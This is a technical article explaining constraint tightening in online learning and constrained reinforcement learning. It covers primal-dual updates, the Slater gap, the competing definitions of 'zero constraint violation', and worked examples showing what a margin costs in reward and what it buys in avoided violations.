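# Constraint tightening for zero constraint violation in online learning and reinforcement learning

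## Learning under a constraint, and what "zero violation" means

Constraint tightening is a technique for learning algorithms that must keep a cost below a limit. If the true requirement is cost ≤ b, the designer gives the algorithm the stricter requirement cost ≤ b − κ, where the positive number κ is the margin. Such algorithms usually exceed their limit while they are still learning. With a large enough margin, the cost still stays within the true limit, or slack at other times makes up for the excess. Researchers use the technique in online learning, where an algorithm makes a long series of decisions and sees the result of each before the next, and in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that its actions change.

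Papers in online learning and reinforcement learning use "zero constraint violation" to mean at least four different guarantees. The weakest allows a learner to violate the constraint in half of all rounds. Telling these guarantees apart requires some familiarity with the two mathematical settings and the update rule that most of the algorithms share.

### Online convex optimisation

The simpler setting is a repeated game of T rounds. In round t the learner picks a decision xₜ from some simple bounded region, such as a ball. An adversary then reveals a convex loss function fₜ (convex means that the loss at the midpoint of two decisions is at most the average of their two losses), and the learner pays fₜ(xₜ). The losses need not follow any pattern, so no algorithm can promise a small loss in each round. The usual yardstick is regret, the learner's total loss compared with that of the best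 fixed decision in hindsight:

Regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x⋆), where x⋆ minimises the second sum among all decisions with g(x⋆) ≤ 0.

The function g expresses the constraint, so a limit b on some cost becomes g(x) = cost(x) − b. An algorithm does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, because its average regret per round then approaches zero. The standard method, projected gradient descent, achieves regret of order √T, the best possible rate for general convex losses. After 10,000 rounds, that is an average regret of 0.01 per round, times a constant.

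Gradient descent with projection never breaks the constraint, because after each step it moves the decision to the nearest point that satisfies g(x) ≤ 0. Researchers at first gave this up for computational reasons that had little to do with safety. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2011), in *Trading Regret for Efficiency*, pointed out that projecting onto a complicated feasible set is itself an optimisation problem, which the learner must solve in every round. They therefore required only a long-term constraint, Σ g(xₜ) ≤ 0, and allowed violations in individual rounds. Their learner is given g in advance and could project if it had the computing time. A reinforcement learner typically cannot project, because the constraint values its behaviour will produce are not known beforehand.

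### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning adds a state to the picture. In a Markov decision process the environment is in one of finitely many states s. The learner takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit b. With R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy and C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is

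maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use the example of a car that should reach its destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars. They add up rewards and costs over episodes of fixed length. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, consider an endless run in which a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1. Some papers require a safety score to stay above a threshold and others require a cost to stay below one, but this is only a difference in sign and the mathematics is the same.

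Some optimal policy always picks a single action in each state when there is no constraint, but a limit on expected cost may require the best policy to randomise. Suppose a problem has one state, one step and two actions, a cautious one with reward 0 and cost 0 and a risky one with reward 1 and cost 1. If the limit on expected cost is 0.3, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 0.3. The usual recursive method for solving decision processes, which chooses the best action state by state, can fail on problems like this.

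Linear programming works instead, after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action:

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. If rewards and costs carry the same factor, then R(π) = Σ q(s, a) r(s, a) and C(π) = Σ q(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in q, although neither is linear in the policy. The whole problem becomes a linear programme: choose q ≥ 0 to maximise Σ q(s, a) r(s, a), subject to the limit Σ q(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b and to one balance equation for each state,

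Σₐ q(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′, and ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The balance equation requires that visits to a state come either from the start or from a transition into it. The policy follows from the solution by division: π(a | s) is q(s, a) divided by the sum of q(s, ·) over all actions. In this form, tightening the constraint changes a single number, from b to b − κ. The difficulty is that the learner does not know P and has to estimate it from experience.

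Regret in this setting is the sum over episodes of R(π⋆) − R(πₖ), where π⋆ is the best policy within the limit and πₖ is the policy in episode k. Efroni and colleagues note that a policy that breaks the limit can get more reward than π⋆, which makes its term negative, so low regret may simply reflect many violations. They therefore also study a stricter version that adds up only the positive terms.

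### A price on the constraint, and why it reacts late

A fixed penalty fails as a replacement for projection. It adds to the loss a constant times the excess over the limit, and that constant stays the same however often the learner has gone over it. Mahdavi and colleagues proved that for any such constant there are losses and a constraint for which either the regret or the total violation grows in proportion to T.

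The remedy is a weight that moves. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ g(x), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ, the dual variable or multiplier, acts as a price per unit of violation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it in these terms, as a learned price that rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is on the safe side. The solution of the constrained problem is a saddle point of L, a pair at which no change of x lowers L and no change of λ raises it. A primal-dual method looks for that point by moving both variables a little in every round:

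xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η (∇fₜ(xₜ) + λₜ ∇g(xₜ)), put back into the simple region if it has left it,

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η g(xₜ)).

Here η is the step size. In a CMDP, the excess C(πₖ) − b replaces g(xₜ), and a policy update replaces the gradient step. Mahdavi and colleagues add a small quadratic term that keeps λ from growing too large. Without a margin, they obtain regret of order √T and a total excess of order at most T^(3/4).

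The constraint's multiplier rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit, and most of these algorithms start it at zero, so the learner begins as if there were no limit. For example, let the loss be −x on the interval from 0 to 1, so a larger x is always better, and let the limit be x ≤ 0.5, with η = 0.5 and both variables starting at 0. The correct multiplier is 1, where the gain from increasing x equals the penalty. The decision reaches 0.5 in round 2 and 1 in round 3, while the multiplier is still zero. The multiplier then rises by 0.25 a round and reaches 1 in round 7, but the decision falls only once the multiplier is above 1. The decision drops below 0.5 in round 11, after eight rounds over the limit. By then the multiplier is 1.75, and the next step takes the decision to 0, where the gain is zero.

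Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe the same behaviour in terms of control engineering. The Lagrange multiplier adds up past excess over the limit, which makes it an integral controller, and integral controllers tend to oscillate. In continuous time, the two updates combine into the equation of a damped oscillator, where the curvature of the loss and the constraint provides the damping. With enough damping, the oscillations eventually die out. In one task from the robot benchmark Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. The calculation above shows the same lag, where the multiplier peaks just as the decision comes back under the limit.

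Proofs that such methods converge offer limited reassurance because they have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many bad policies before the penalty takes full effect. The problem persists in newer methods. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the root cause as multiplier updates that "inherently lag behind" the policy, so that training alternates between too little penalty and too much. One response is a controller that adjusts the multiplier faster, whereas a margin lowers the level around which the cost swings.

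The price update also explains why net guarantees come so easily to these methods. Since λₜ₊₁ is at least λₜ + η g(xₜ), adding up all rounds from a starting price of zero gives

Σ g(xₜ) ≤ λ / η, where λ is the price after the last round.

A bound on the dual variable therefore bounds the sum of all excesses. In the small calculation, the sum over the first ten rounds is 3.0, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 3.5. But that sum includes negative terms, because slack lowers the dual variable just as excess raises it. The inequality does not restrict how far individual rounds go above or below the limit.

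### The Slater gap

How high the price must go depends on how much room the problem leaves. The Slater gap ζ is the distance below the limit that the safest available policy can keep:

ζ = max over π of (b − C(π)).

When there are several constraints, a policy's slack is its smallest slack across them. In the problem with the cautious and the risky action, the cautious action has zero constraint cost, so ζ = 0.3. If the margin is larger than ζ, no policy satisfies the tightened constraints.

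The gap limits the price through a short argument. Let π⁰ be the safest policy and λ⋆ the price at the saddle point. At that price no policy does better than π⋆ once its slack counts as income, so R(π⋆) ≥ R(π⁰) + λ⋆ ζ, and hence

λ⋆ ≤ (R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)) / ζ.

For the two-action problem this gives λ⋆ ≤ 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, and λ⋆ is in fact 1. With a gap of 0.01 and the same difference in reward, the bound would be 30. A small gap may therefore mean a large multiplier that takes a long time to build up, which is why 1/ζ appears in so many of the bounds in this literature.

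Slater's condition holds when the gap ζ is positive. Some analyses do not need it: *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) bounds the sum of positive excesses after t rounds by order √t log t. Tightening does need it, because with ζ = 0 any positive margin makes the problem infeasible. It also matters whether the learner knows a safe policy or only knows that one exists. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes these two cases. Its learner starts with one safe policy whose slack it knows, and that slack can be much smaller than ζ.

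### Four guarantees under one name

Suppose the expected cost of a learner's policy in episode k differs from the limit by eₖ, and the differences over four episodes are +0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.4.

| Guarantee | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Net violation at most zero | Σ eₖ ≤ 0 | Holds: the sum is −0.1 |
| Zero strong violation | Σ max(0, eₖ) = 0 | Fails: the sum is 0.4 |
| Per-episode feasibility | eₖ ≤ 0 in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | This run fails, in episodes 1 and 3 |
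| Feasible final policy, in expectation | Average of C(π) over training runs ≤ b, for the policy π that training returns | The four episodes do not settle it |

By the net measure, this learner has zero violation, although two of its four policies broke the limit. Efroni and colleagues refer to such effects as "error cancellations". The result also depends on when learning stops. The running total is 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and then −0.1, so stopping after the third episode would have left the learner over budget. The long-term constraint of Mahdavi and colleagues is also a net measure, and their method for meeting it with a margin still lets many single rounds break the tightened constraint.

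The net measure is appropriate when the limit is a budget for the whole period, such as the average power use of a wireless sensor, because slack on Tuesday then offsets excess on Monday. It also suffices when the goal is one good decision at the end and violations during learning don't matter. For a convex g, the average of all decisions satisfies g(average) ≤ (1/T) Σ g(xₜ), so a net violation of at most zero makes the average decision feasible. In a CMDP the same holds for the average occupancy measure. A policy drawn at random from the four in the example has an expected cost 0.025 below the limit.

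Other harms do not average out. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may cause irreversible damage, and power grids, where each overload adds thermal or mechanical stress. Giving one patient too little anaesthetic does not undo the harm of giving another too much. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, raise the same objection in the online setting, where one decision far inside the limit can offset many outside it.

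Strong violation adds up only the positive parts, so slack in one round can't cancel a violation in another. It is zero only if every round respects the limit. Most papers that use this measure prove a weaker result, that the sum grows slowly. Yi and colleagues get strong violation of order T^(1/4) and regret of order √T. They replace g with max(0, g) in the update of the Lagrange multiplier, so that slack no longer lowers the multiplier. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) makes a similar change for CMDPs and obtains order √K over K episodes. Zuo and colleagues reach a bound that is constant up to logarithmic factors, which is much better but still allows some episodes to exceed the limit.

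Papers use "hard" in different senses. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* bounds "hard constraint violation", and its bound grows with the number of episodes. Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" to mean that no episode may violate the constraint.

That last requirement is per-episode feasibility. Zuo and Stradi require all constraints to hold simultaneously in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, a whole training run has at least a 99 per cent chance of containing no infeasible policy. A separate 99 per cent guarantee for each episode would be far weaker, since it would allow an average of ten violations over 1,000 episodes. The joint guarantee requires a policy already known to be safe and an upper bound on its cost, because the learner has to act in the first episode before it has any data.

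The guarantee of Bai and colleagues covers only the policy returned at the end of training, not the policies the algorithm tries along the way, and it holds in expectation over the randomness of training. If half of all training runs returned a policy 0.2 under the limit and the other half returned one 0.1 over it, the average would be 0.05 under, and the guarantee would be met. Someone who trains once could still deploy a policy that exceeds the limit.

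### Expected costs and simulated experience

In a CMDP, all four guarantees concern C(π), the expected cost of a run under the policy. A single run can have a much higher cost. The policy that takes the risky action with probability 0.3 exactly meets its limit of 0.3 in every episode, so it has no violation by any of the measures above, but three in ten runs have a cost of 1, more than three times the limit.

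The algorithm that Zuo and Stradi analyse deliberately uses this. At the start of an episode, it has a safe baseline policy and a promising candidate whose cost it can only bound from above. It picks one of the two at random and follows it for the whole episode. Suppose the limit is 10, the baseline costs at most 6 and the candidate at most 14. Choosing the baseline with probability (14 − 10) / (14 − 6) = 1/2 keeps the overall expected cost at or below 10, so the episode counts as feasible. In about half of such episodes, however, the learner runs a policy whose own expected cost may be as high as 14. This lets it gather data on candidates before it knows they are safe. An application can probably accept this if the cost represents energy use, but hardly if it represents collisions.

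The settings also differ in where the experience comes from. Bai and colleagues assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the algorithm queries. The algorithm can query a dangerous state without anyone being in it, and a poor intermediate policy wastes only computing time, so it makes sense to ask for a guarantee about the final policy. The learner of Efroni and colleagues has no simulator. It observes costs only along the paths it takes, so exploration can cause real violations of the limit during learning.

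*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies a learner that acts in episodes. It distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a small violation, from strict feasibility, which allows none. In the strict case the algorithm plans with the tightened limit b − κ, and in the relaxed case with a limit slightly above b.

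## What a safety margin buys and what it costs

Planning with the limit b − κ instead of b usually reduces the reward, because the best policy often reaches the limit. This loss depends only on the problem and the margin, while the benefit also depends on the learning algorithm, because the margin has to offset that algorithm's overshoot.

### The price of a margin

Let π⋆ be the best policy within the true limit, and let π⁰ be the safest policy, whose cost is ζ below the limit. Suppose the learner tosses a biased coin before each episode. With probability κ/ζ it follows π⁰ for the whole episode, and otherwise it follows π⋆. Since π⋆ has a slack of at least zero, the expected slack of this mixture is at least

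(1 − κ/ζ) · 0 + (κ/ζ) · ζ = κ.

The mixture therefore satisfies the tightened limit. The best policy under that limit earns at least as much as the mixture does. Writing R⋆(b) for the highest expected reward under a limit b, this gives

R⋆(b) − R⋆(b − κ) ≤ (κ/ζ) · (R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)).

Nobody has to run the mixture, since it only serves to prove that some policy within the tightened limit does at least that well. Bai and colleagues make the argument with occupancy measures. They drop the safe policy's reward, which cannot be negative, and this leaves a loss of at most κ/ζ for normalised rewards between 0 and 1. Averaging occupancy measures has the same effect as tossing the coin once per episode. This matters because averaging the two policies' action probabilities state by state would generally produce different visits and a different cost.

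The same argument works in more general settings. With several constraints, π⁰ has a slack of at least ζ in each, so a single mixture satisfies all the tightened limits. *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021) applies the argument to a constraint on a convex function of several average costs. Because the function is convex, the mixture's constraint value is at most the weighted average of the two policies' values. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies it to parameterized policies, where some setting of the parameters must reproduce the mixture at least approximately.

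Suppose a risky policy has reward 1 and cost 0.8, a cautious policy has reward 0.4 and cost 0.2, and the cost limit is 0.5. The Slater gap is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The optimum uses each policy half the time and has a reward of 0.7. A margin of 0.05 lowers the limit to 0.45, which reduces the share of the risky policy from 1/2 to 5/12 and the reward to 0.65. The bound on the lost reward is (0.05/0.3) · (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.05, which equals the actual loss.

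The bound is exact here because every policy is a mixture of the same two. Suppose there is also a middle policy with reward 0.7 and cost 0.4. The optimum is now a mixture of the middle and risky policies, with reward 0.775. The same margin lowers this reward by 0.0375, while the bound allows a loss of 0.0625. The mixture argument reduces cost by shifting weight to the safest policy. The new optimum shifts weight to the middle policy instead, which gives up less reward for the same reduction in cost.

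The dual variable offers another way to calculate the loss. Let λ(κ) be its value at the saddle point of the tightened problem. At that price, no policy does better than the tightened optimum once slack counts as income, and this includes π⋆. Hence

R⋆(b − κ) ≥ R(π⋆) + λ(κ) · (b − κ − C(π⋆)) ≥ R⋆(b) − λ(κ) · κ,

where the last step uses C(π⋆) ≤ b. The loss is at most λ(κ) · κ. Mahdavi and colleagues derive the bound this way for online learning, as do Akhtar, Bedi and Rajawat (2020), in *Conservative Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, for convex problems in which the learner sees only random samples of the loss and the constraints. Applying the same argument at the untightened saddle point shows that the loss is at least λ⋆ · κ. For a small margin these two values are usually close, so the dual variable is the marginal price of the margin, the reward lost per unit of tightening.

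In the two-policy problem, the reward lost per unit of margin is 1 at every limit between 0.2 and 0.8. With the middle policy included, it is 0.75 while the limit is above 0.4 and 1.5 below that. A margin of 0.2 that takes the limit past 0.4 reduces the optimal reward by 0.225, which is between the lower bound of 0.15 and the upper bound of 0.3. The loss per unit never falls as the margin grows, because the optimal policy first reduces cost in the ways that lose the least reward.

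This reading relies on strong duality, meaning that the saddle-point value equals the constrained optimal value. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) uses the fact that strong duality holds for CMDPs under Slater's condition. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) also proves the earlier bound on λ⋆, and multiplying that bound by κ gives the same expression as the mixture argument.

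Mahdavi and colleagues bound the performance lost to tightening by assuming, instead of a gap of ζ, that the constraint function has a minimum steepness at the edge of the tightened region. The flatter the constraint, the further the decision may have to move to gain a slack of κ. If g is convex and the decision region has diameter D, a gap of ζ guarantees a steepness of at least (ζ − κ)/D.

### Cancelling the overshoot

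Now suppose that an algorithm, when it works with the limit b − κ, exceeds that limit by a net total of at most V_T over T rounds:

Σ (C(πₜ) − (b − κ)) ≤ V_T.

Moving the margin to the other side gives the net violation of the true limit:

Σ (C(πₜ) − b) ≤ V_T − κT.

Setting κ = V_T/T makes the right-hand side zero, because the margin adds slack of κ in each of T rounds, for a total of V_T, which offsets the whole overshoot.

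The regret has two parts. The algorithm falls short of the tightened optimum by its usual regret, and the tightened optimum falls short of the true one by the price of the margin in each round. Over T rounds that price adds up to at most

T · (κ/ζ) · (R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)) = (V_T/ζ) · (R(π⋆) − R(π⁰)).

Ignoring the range of the rewards, the final regret is therefore on the order of the larger of the base regret and V_T/ζ. If the base regret and V_T grow at the same rate, zero net violation leaves the regret's rate unchanged. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) relies on this, choosing a margin of the same order as its two error bounds. If V_T grows faster than the base regret, the margin makes the regret worse, which is why Mahdavi and colleagues get regret of order T^(3/4) and Akhtar and colleagues get the equivalent of √T.

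Assume V_T = 2√T in the two-policy example. Over 10,000 rounds the overshoot is at most 200, so κ = 0.02. This margin reduces reward by 0.02 per round, or 200 out of a possible 7,000 in total. Over 25 rounds the overshoot is at most 10, so κ = 0.4. The tightened limit is then 0.1, and no policy is feasible because even the cautious one has a constraint cost of 0.2.

The bound is useless over so few rounds anyway. A learner that always took the risky policy would exceed the true limit by 0.3 a round, or 7.5 in total, and the bound allows 10. With this V_T, the margin is smaller than the gap only if the horizon is at least 45 rounds. For any bound of the form c√T, the horizon has to exceed (c/ζ)², so halving the gap quadruples the minimum horizon. With a bound of 2T^(3/4) and the same gap of 0.3, the minimum would be almost 2,000 rounds.

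If the margin makes the problem infeasible, a linear-programming solver would report that no solution exists, but a primal-dual learner would keep running. Its dual variable would rise in every round, because every policy exceeds the tightened limit, and in a long enough run this would push the learner to the cautious policy, which satisfies the true limit but earns only 0.4. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, handle a tightened problem that may have no solution by maximising the Lagrangian, which has a best policy for any fixed value of the dual variable.

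The argument uses a proven upper bound on the overshoot, and such bounds are often far above the overshoot seen in practice. Akhtar and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that had to predict income while keeping its predictions nearly uncorrelated with sex. They kept the margin proportional to 1/√T, as in the theory, but chose the constant by trial to minimize violation without noticeably worsening the objective. They report that the violation fell to almost zero. This result supports the mechanism, but the theorem's guarantee no longer covers a margin tuned this way.

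### The margin changes the overshoot it has to cover

The calculation above treats V_T as a fixed number. In fact V_T is the overshoot of the tightened problem, which leaves the safest policy a slack of only ζ − κ. Less slack can mean a higher dual variable. Repeating the earlier bound on λ⋆ for the tightened problem gives

λ(κ) ≤ (R⋆(b − κ) − R(π⁰)) / (ζ − κ).

A primal-dual algorithm increases its dual variable only when it exceeds the limit, so a larger dual variable can mean more overshoot. More overshoot requires a larger margin, which leaves even less slack and can push the dual variable higher again. To guarantee that the margin cancels the overshoot, a proof must show that this cycle stops.

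*Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment on how constraint violation changes with slack. The learner chooses points in a five-dimensional ball under five noisy linear constraints, and the centre of the ball satisfies each constraint with an average slack of ζ. The mean violation was 10.19 at ζ = 0.05 and 6.73 at ζ = 0.15. It was zero from ζ = 0.3 upwards, where the learner stayed away from the boundary.

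In that set-up, the gap equals the right-hand side of each constraint. A margin of 0.1 would lower a limit of 0.15 to 0.05 and raise the learner's expected overshoot from 6.73 to 10.19. A designer who sizes the margin from a trial run without a margin may therefore make it too small.

The paper presents these results as matching its theoretical rate of √T/ζ, but they fit only loosely. At that rate, violation would drop threefold between the two smaller gaps, whereas the measured violation fell by a third. The results do not contradict the theory, which gives an upper bound, but they suggest that violation can be much less sensitive to the gap than the bounds imply.

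The usual way to avoid this circularity is to require κ ≤ ζ/2. At least half the slack then remains, and the dual variable is at most twice the reward range divided by ζ. This makes it possible to prove a single bound V that holds for every margin up to ζ/2. Setting κ = V/T then works if V/T ≤ ζ/2, or equivalently T ≥ 2V/ζ. In the two-policy example with V = 2√T, this requirement raises the minimum horizon from 45 rounds to 178.

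Akhtar and colleagues follow this approach, but their constants make the regret bound depend on ζ more strongly than the 1/ζ in V_T/ζ. Their bound on the dual variable is proportional to 1/ζ, their bound on the overshoot contains 1/ζ², and the regret added by the margin contributes another factor of 1/ζ. When ζ is small, halving it therefore multiplies their regret bound by roughly eight. Zuo and colleagues use a margin that starts large and shrinks, so they cannot satisfy the condition κ ≤ ζ/2 in the early episodes. They assume the worst possible error for those episodes and include it in the constant in their violation bound.

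### Where the argument breaks down

When ζ = 0, there is no strictly feasible solution to mix with. This rules out equality constraints, because requiring a cost to equal 0.5 means requiring it to be both at most 0.5 and at least 0.5, and slack in one limit violates the other. A margin of 0.05 on both would require the cost to be at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, which is impossible. A designer can replace the equality with a narrow band, but the band's width then limits the margin.

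Slack is also harder to obtain when an adversary chooses the constraints, because the safest policy then needs slack in every round. If the constraints come from a fixed distribution, it needs slack only under the average constraint. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) defines the gap separately for the two cases. Under the adversarial definition, a policy with a slack of 0.4 in every round but one, and none in that round, has a gap of zero.

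The same paper states a condition on how large the gap should be for a given horizon. With m constraints and H steps per episode, it is

ζ ≥ T^(−1/8) · H · √(112m).

With one constraint, one step and a gap of 0.3, this requires about 2.4 trillion episodes. That figure reflects the looseness of the proof more than the algorithm itself. Still, "for sufficiently large T" can mean more episodes than any application will run.

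A lack of slack is more serious when constraint values are noisy. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) considers a learner that sees each constraint value with a random error and does not know any decision with positive slack. At a fixed noise level, if this learner guarantees regret of order √T, its final total excess is at least of order √(T log T) in the worst case. The proof compares two constraints that differ only by a constant and that the learner can tell apart only slowly. A margin large enough to protect the learner under the stricter constraint loses too much reward under the looser one. No choice of κ can therefore give both √T regret and zero net violation in that setting.

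Often a gap exists but the designer does not know its size, ζ, which usually appears in the formulas for the margin κ and the cap on the dual variable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), for example, uses a margin of εζ/32 and caps the dual variable at 8/ζ, where ε is the loss of reward that the designer accepts. If the designer believes that ζ is 0.3 when it is really 0.03, the cap will be about 27. With rewards between 0 and 1, the dual variable might need to be as high as 33 to make the policy respect the limit, and the cap would prevent it from getting there.

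Underestimating the slack is safer than overestimating it. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) notes that the largest achievable slack is hard to estimate in practice, but that any positive lower bound on it can be used instead, with a different sample requirement. The slack of the known safe policy in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* is such a lower bound. The primal-dual algorithm of Liu and colleagues requires only the cost c⁰ of some safe policy, not the policy itself, and its regret bound then contains 1/(b − c⁰) instead of 1/ζ. In the two-policy example, a designer who knew only of a policy with cost 0.45 would have to use a slack of 0.05, and this factor would rise from 3.3 to 20.

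Slack in some rounds cannot cancel strong violation in others, even when the gap is large and known. In the example with T = 10,000 and κ = 0.02, the learner works with a limit of 0.48. Suppose its cost is 0.68 in each of the first 1,000 rounds and exactly 0.48 afterwards. Its total overshoot of the tightened limit is 200, as assumed. The early rounds exceed the true limit by 0.18 each, or 180 in total, and the later rounds have a slack of 0.02 each, also 180 in total, so the net violation is zero. The strong violation is still 180, a tenth less than the 200 for a learner without a margin that overshot the true limit by the same amounts.

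Aggarwal proposes an intermediate measure, the largest total excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds. For constraint values that alternate between −1 and +1, the net violation is 0, this measure is 1 and the strong violation is T/2. The measure equals the reserve needed to cover the excess, such as the capacity of a battery that starts full and recharges whenever consumption is below the allowance. In the example above, the battery would need a capacity of 180, because all the excess comes before any of the slack. A constant margin guarantees that there is no net violation at the end, but the reserve may run out before then.

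Removing the early excess entirely would require a margin of 0.2, if the overshoot stayed the same. Keeping that margin for all 10,000 rounds would reduce the total reward by 2,000. Using it only for the first 1,000 rounds would reduce the reward by 200, the same as the small constant margin. This is why Zuo and colleagues match the margin to the error expected in each episode instead of to the total.

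Noise can make even a well-timed margin inadequate under the strong measure. Aggarwal compares two situations in which a learner picks a number between 0 and 1 and prefers larger values. In the first, the limit is always 0.5, but each reading of the constraint is off by 0.1 in a random direction. In the second, the readings are exact but the limit jumps at random between 0.4 and 0.6, so the readings look identical in both situations. A margin of 0.1 prevents every violation in the second but loses 0.1 of reward per round in the first. Without a margin, the learner exceeds the limit by 0.1 in about half the rounds of the second. Aggarwal proves that for every learner, either the expected regret in the first or the expected strong violation in the second is at least T/30.

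## Margins in online convex optimisation

In online convex optimisation, the margin began as a by-product of efforts to reduce computing time. When the decision is a matrix that must stay positive semidefinite, as in some methods that learn distances between data points, every projection requires a full eigendecomposition. Mahdavi and colleagues considered using barrier functions to avoid this. A barrier grows without limit towards the edge of the feasible set, which keeps every decision inside, and the regret can still be of order √T. But barrier methods need second derivatives in every round, and for many sets it is unclear how to construct a barrier efficiently. The margin required less computation but gave a weaker guarantee, that the net violation is at most zero.

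### The first margin and its price

A fixed penalty would take even less computation, but it fails when the constraint is too flat. Suppose the loss is −x on the interval from 0 to 1 and the constraint is 0.1(x − 0.5) ≤ 0. Past x = 0.5, each unit of x lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.1 to the excess, so the weight on the excess must be above 10. With a weight of 5, the learner moves to x = 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.05 in every round.

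Mahdavi and colleagues use a moving price instead. Their quadratic term in λ turns the dual update into

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, (1 − νη²) λₜ + η g(xₜ)),

where ν is a constant and the step size η is of order 1/√T. The price loses a small fraction of its value in every round. After the gradient step, the learner only has to bring the decision back into a ball around the feasible set, and rescaling is enough for that.

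Adding up all rounds gives one inequality that contains both guarantees. Let S be the net violation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

Regret + S² / (A√T) ≤ B√T,

where A and B do not depend on T. The squared term comes from the quadratic term in the Lagrangian. The sum over rounds contains λS minus a multiple of √T · λ², the inequality holds for every λ ≥ 0, and the best choice of λ turns this expression into S² divided by a multiple of √T.

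Dropping the squared term leaves a regret of at most B√T. To bound the violation, Mahdavi and colleagues also need a lower bound on the regret. They use the crudest one, −FT, where F is the largest possible difference in loss within one round. This gives S² ≤ A√T · (B√T + FT). The right-hand side grows like T^(3/2), so S is at most of order T^(3/4).

It is hard to get a much stronger result from this inequality when the losses follow no pattern, because regret compares the learner with a single fixed decision. If the losses alternate between −x and +x and the learner happens to alternate between 1 and 0, its regret is −T/2 with no constraint violation.

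Mahdavi and colleagues remove the violation by adding a margin κ. They first merge all the constraints into one by taking their maximum, so that a single margin covers them all. The total overshoot of the tightened limit over T rounds is at most bT^(3/4) for some constant b. Setting κ = bT^(−1/4) cancels it, because the margin also adds up to bT^(3/4) over those rounds. The margin raises the regret to order T^(3/4).

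The loss added by the margin depends on σ, the minimum steepness of the constraint where g(x) = −κ. At the tightened optimum, the gradient of the total loss balances λ∇g. If each loss has slope at most G, the total loss has slope at most GT, so λ ≤ GT/σ and the margin adds at most (G/σ)κT to the total loss.

For example, let the loss be −x and the constraint x² − 0.01 ≤ 0, so that x can be at most 0.1. A margin of 0.0075 lowers this limit to 0.05. The slope of the constraint there is 0.1, so the extra loss per round is at most 0.0075/0.1 = 0.075. The actual extra loss is 0.05, almost seven times the margin. The slope at x = 0.1 is 0.2, so the margin has moved the learner to a flatter part of the constraint.

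Merging the constraints adds a complication at corners, where two steep constraints can meet in a narrow wedge. Tightening both by κ moves the tip of the wedge by κ divided by the sine of half its angle. For a wedge of about 11 degrees, a margin of 0.01 moves the tip by about 0.1. If the best decision is at the tip, the loss can be ten times what one would expect from the steepness of either constraint alone.

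The constants matter as much as the exponent. The proof gives b ≈ 14 for a test problem with a ball of radius 1, one constraint, loss and constraint slopes of at most 1, constraint values between −1 and 1, and a Slater gap of 0.3. For a run of 10,000 rounds, the margin would be 1.4, but no decision in this problem can have slack greater than 1. The margin drops below the Slater gap only for runs longer than about 4.7 million rounds.

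Mahdavi and colleagues also analyse mirror prox for linear constraints. This method takes a trial step, then makes the real step using the gradients at the trial point. They bound both its regret and its violation by order T^(2/3). A linear constraint stays linear when tightened, so by the general cancellation argument a margin of order T^(−1/3) should give zero net violation with regret of order T^(2/3).

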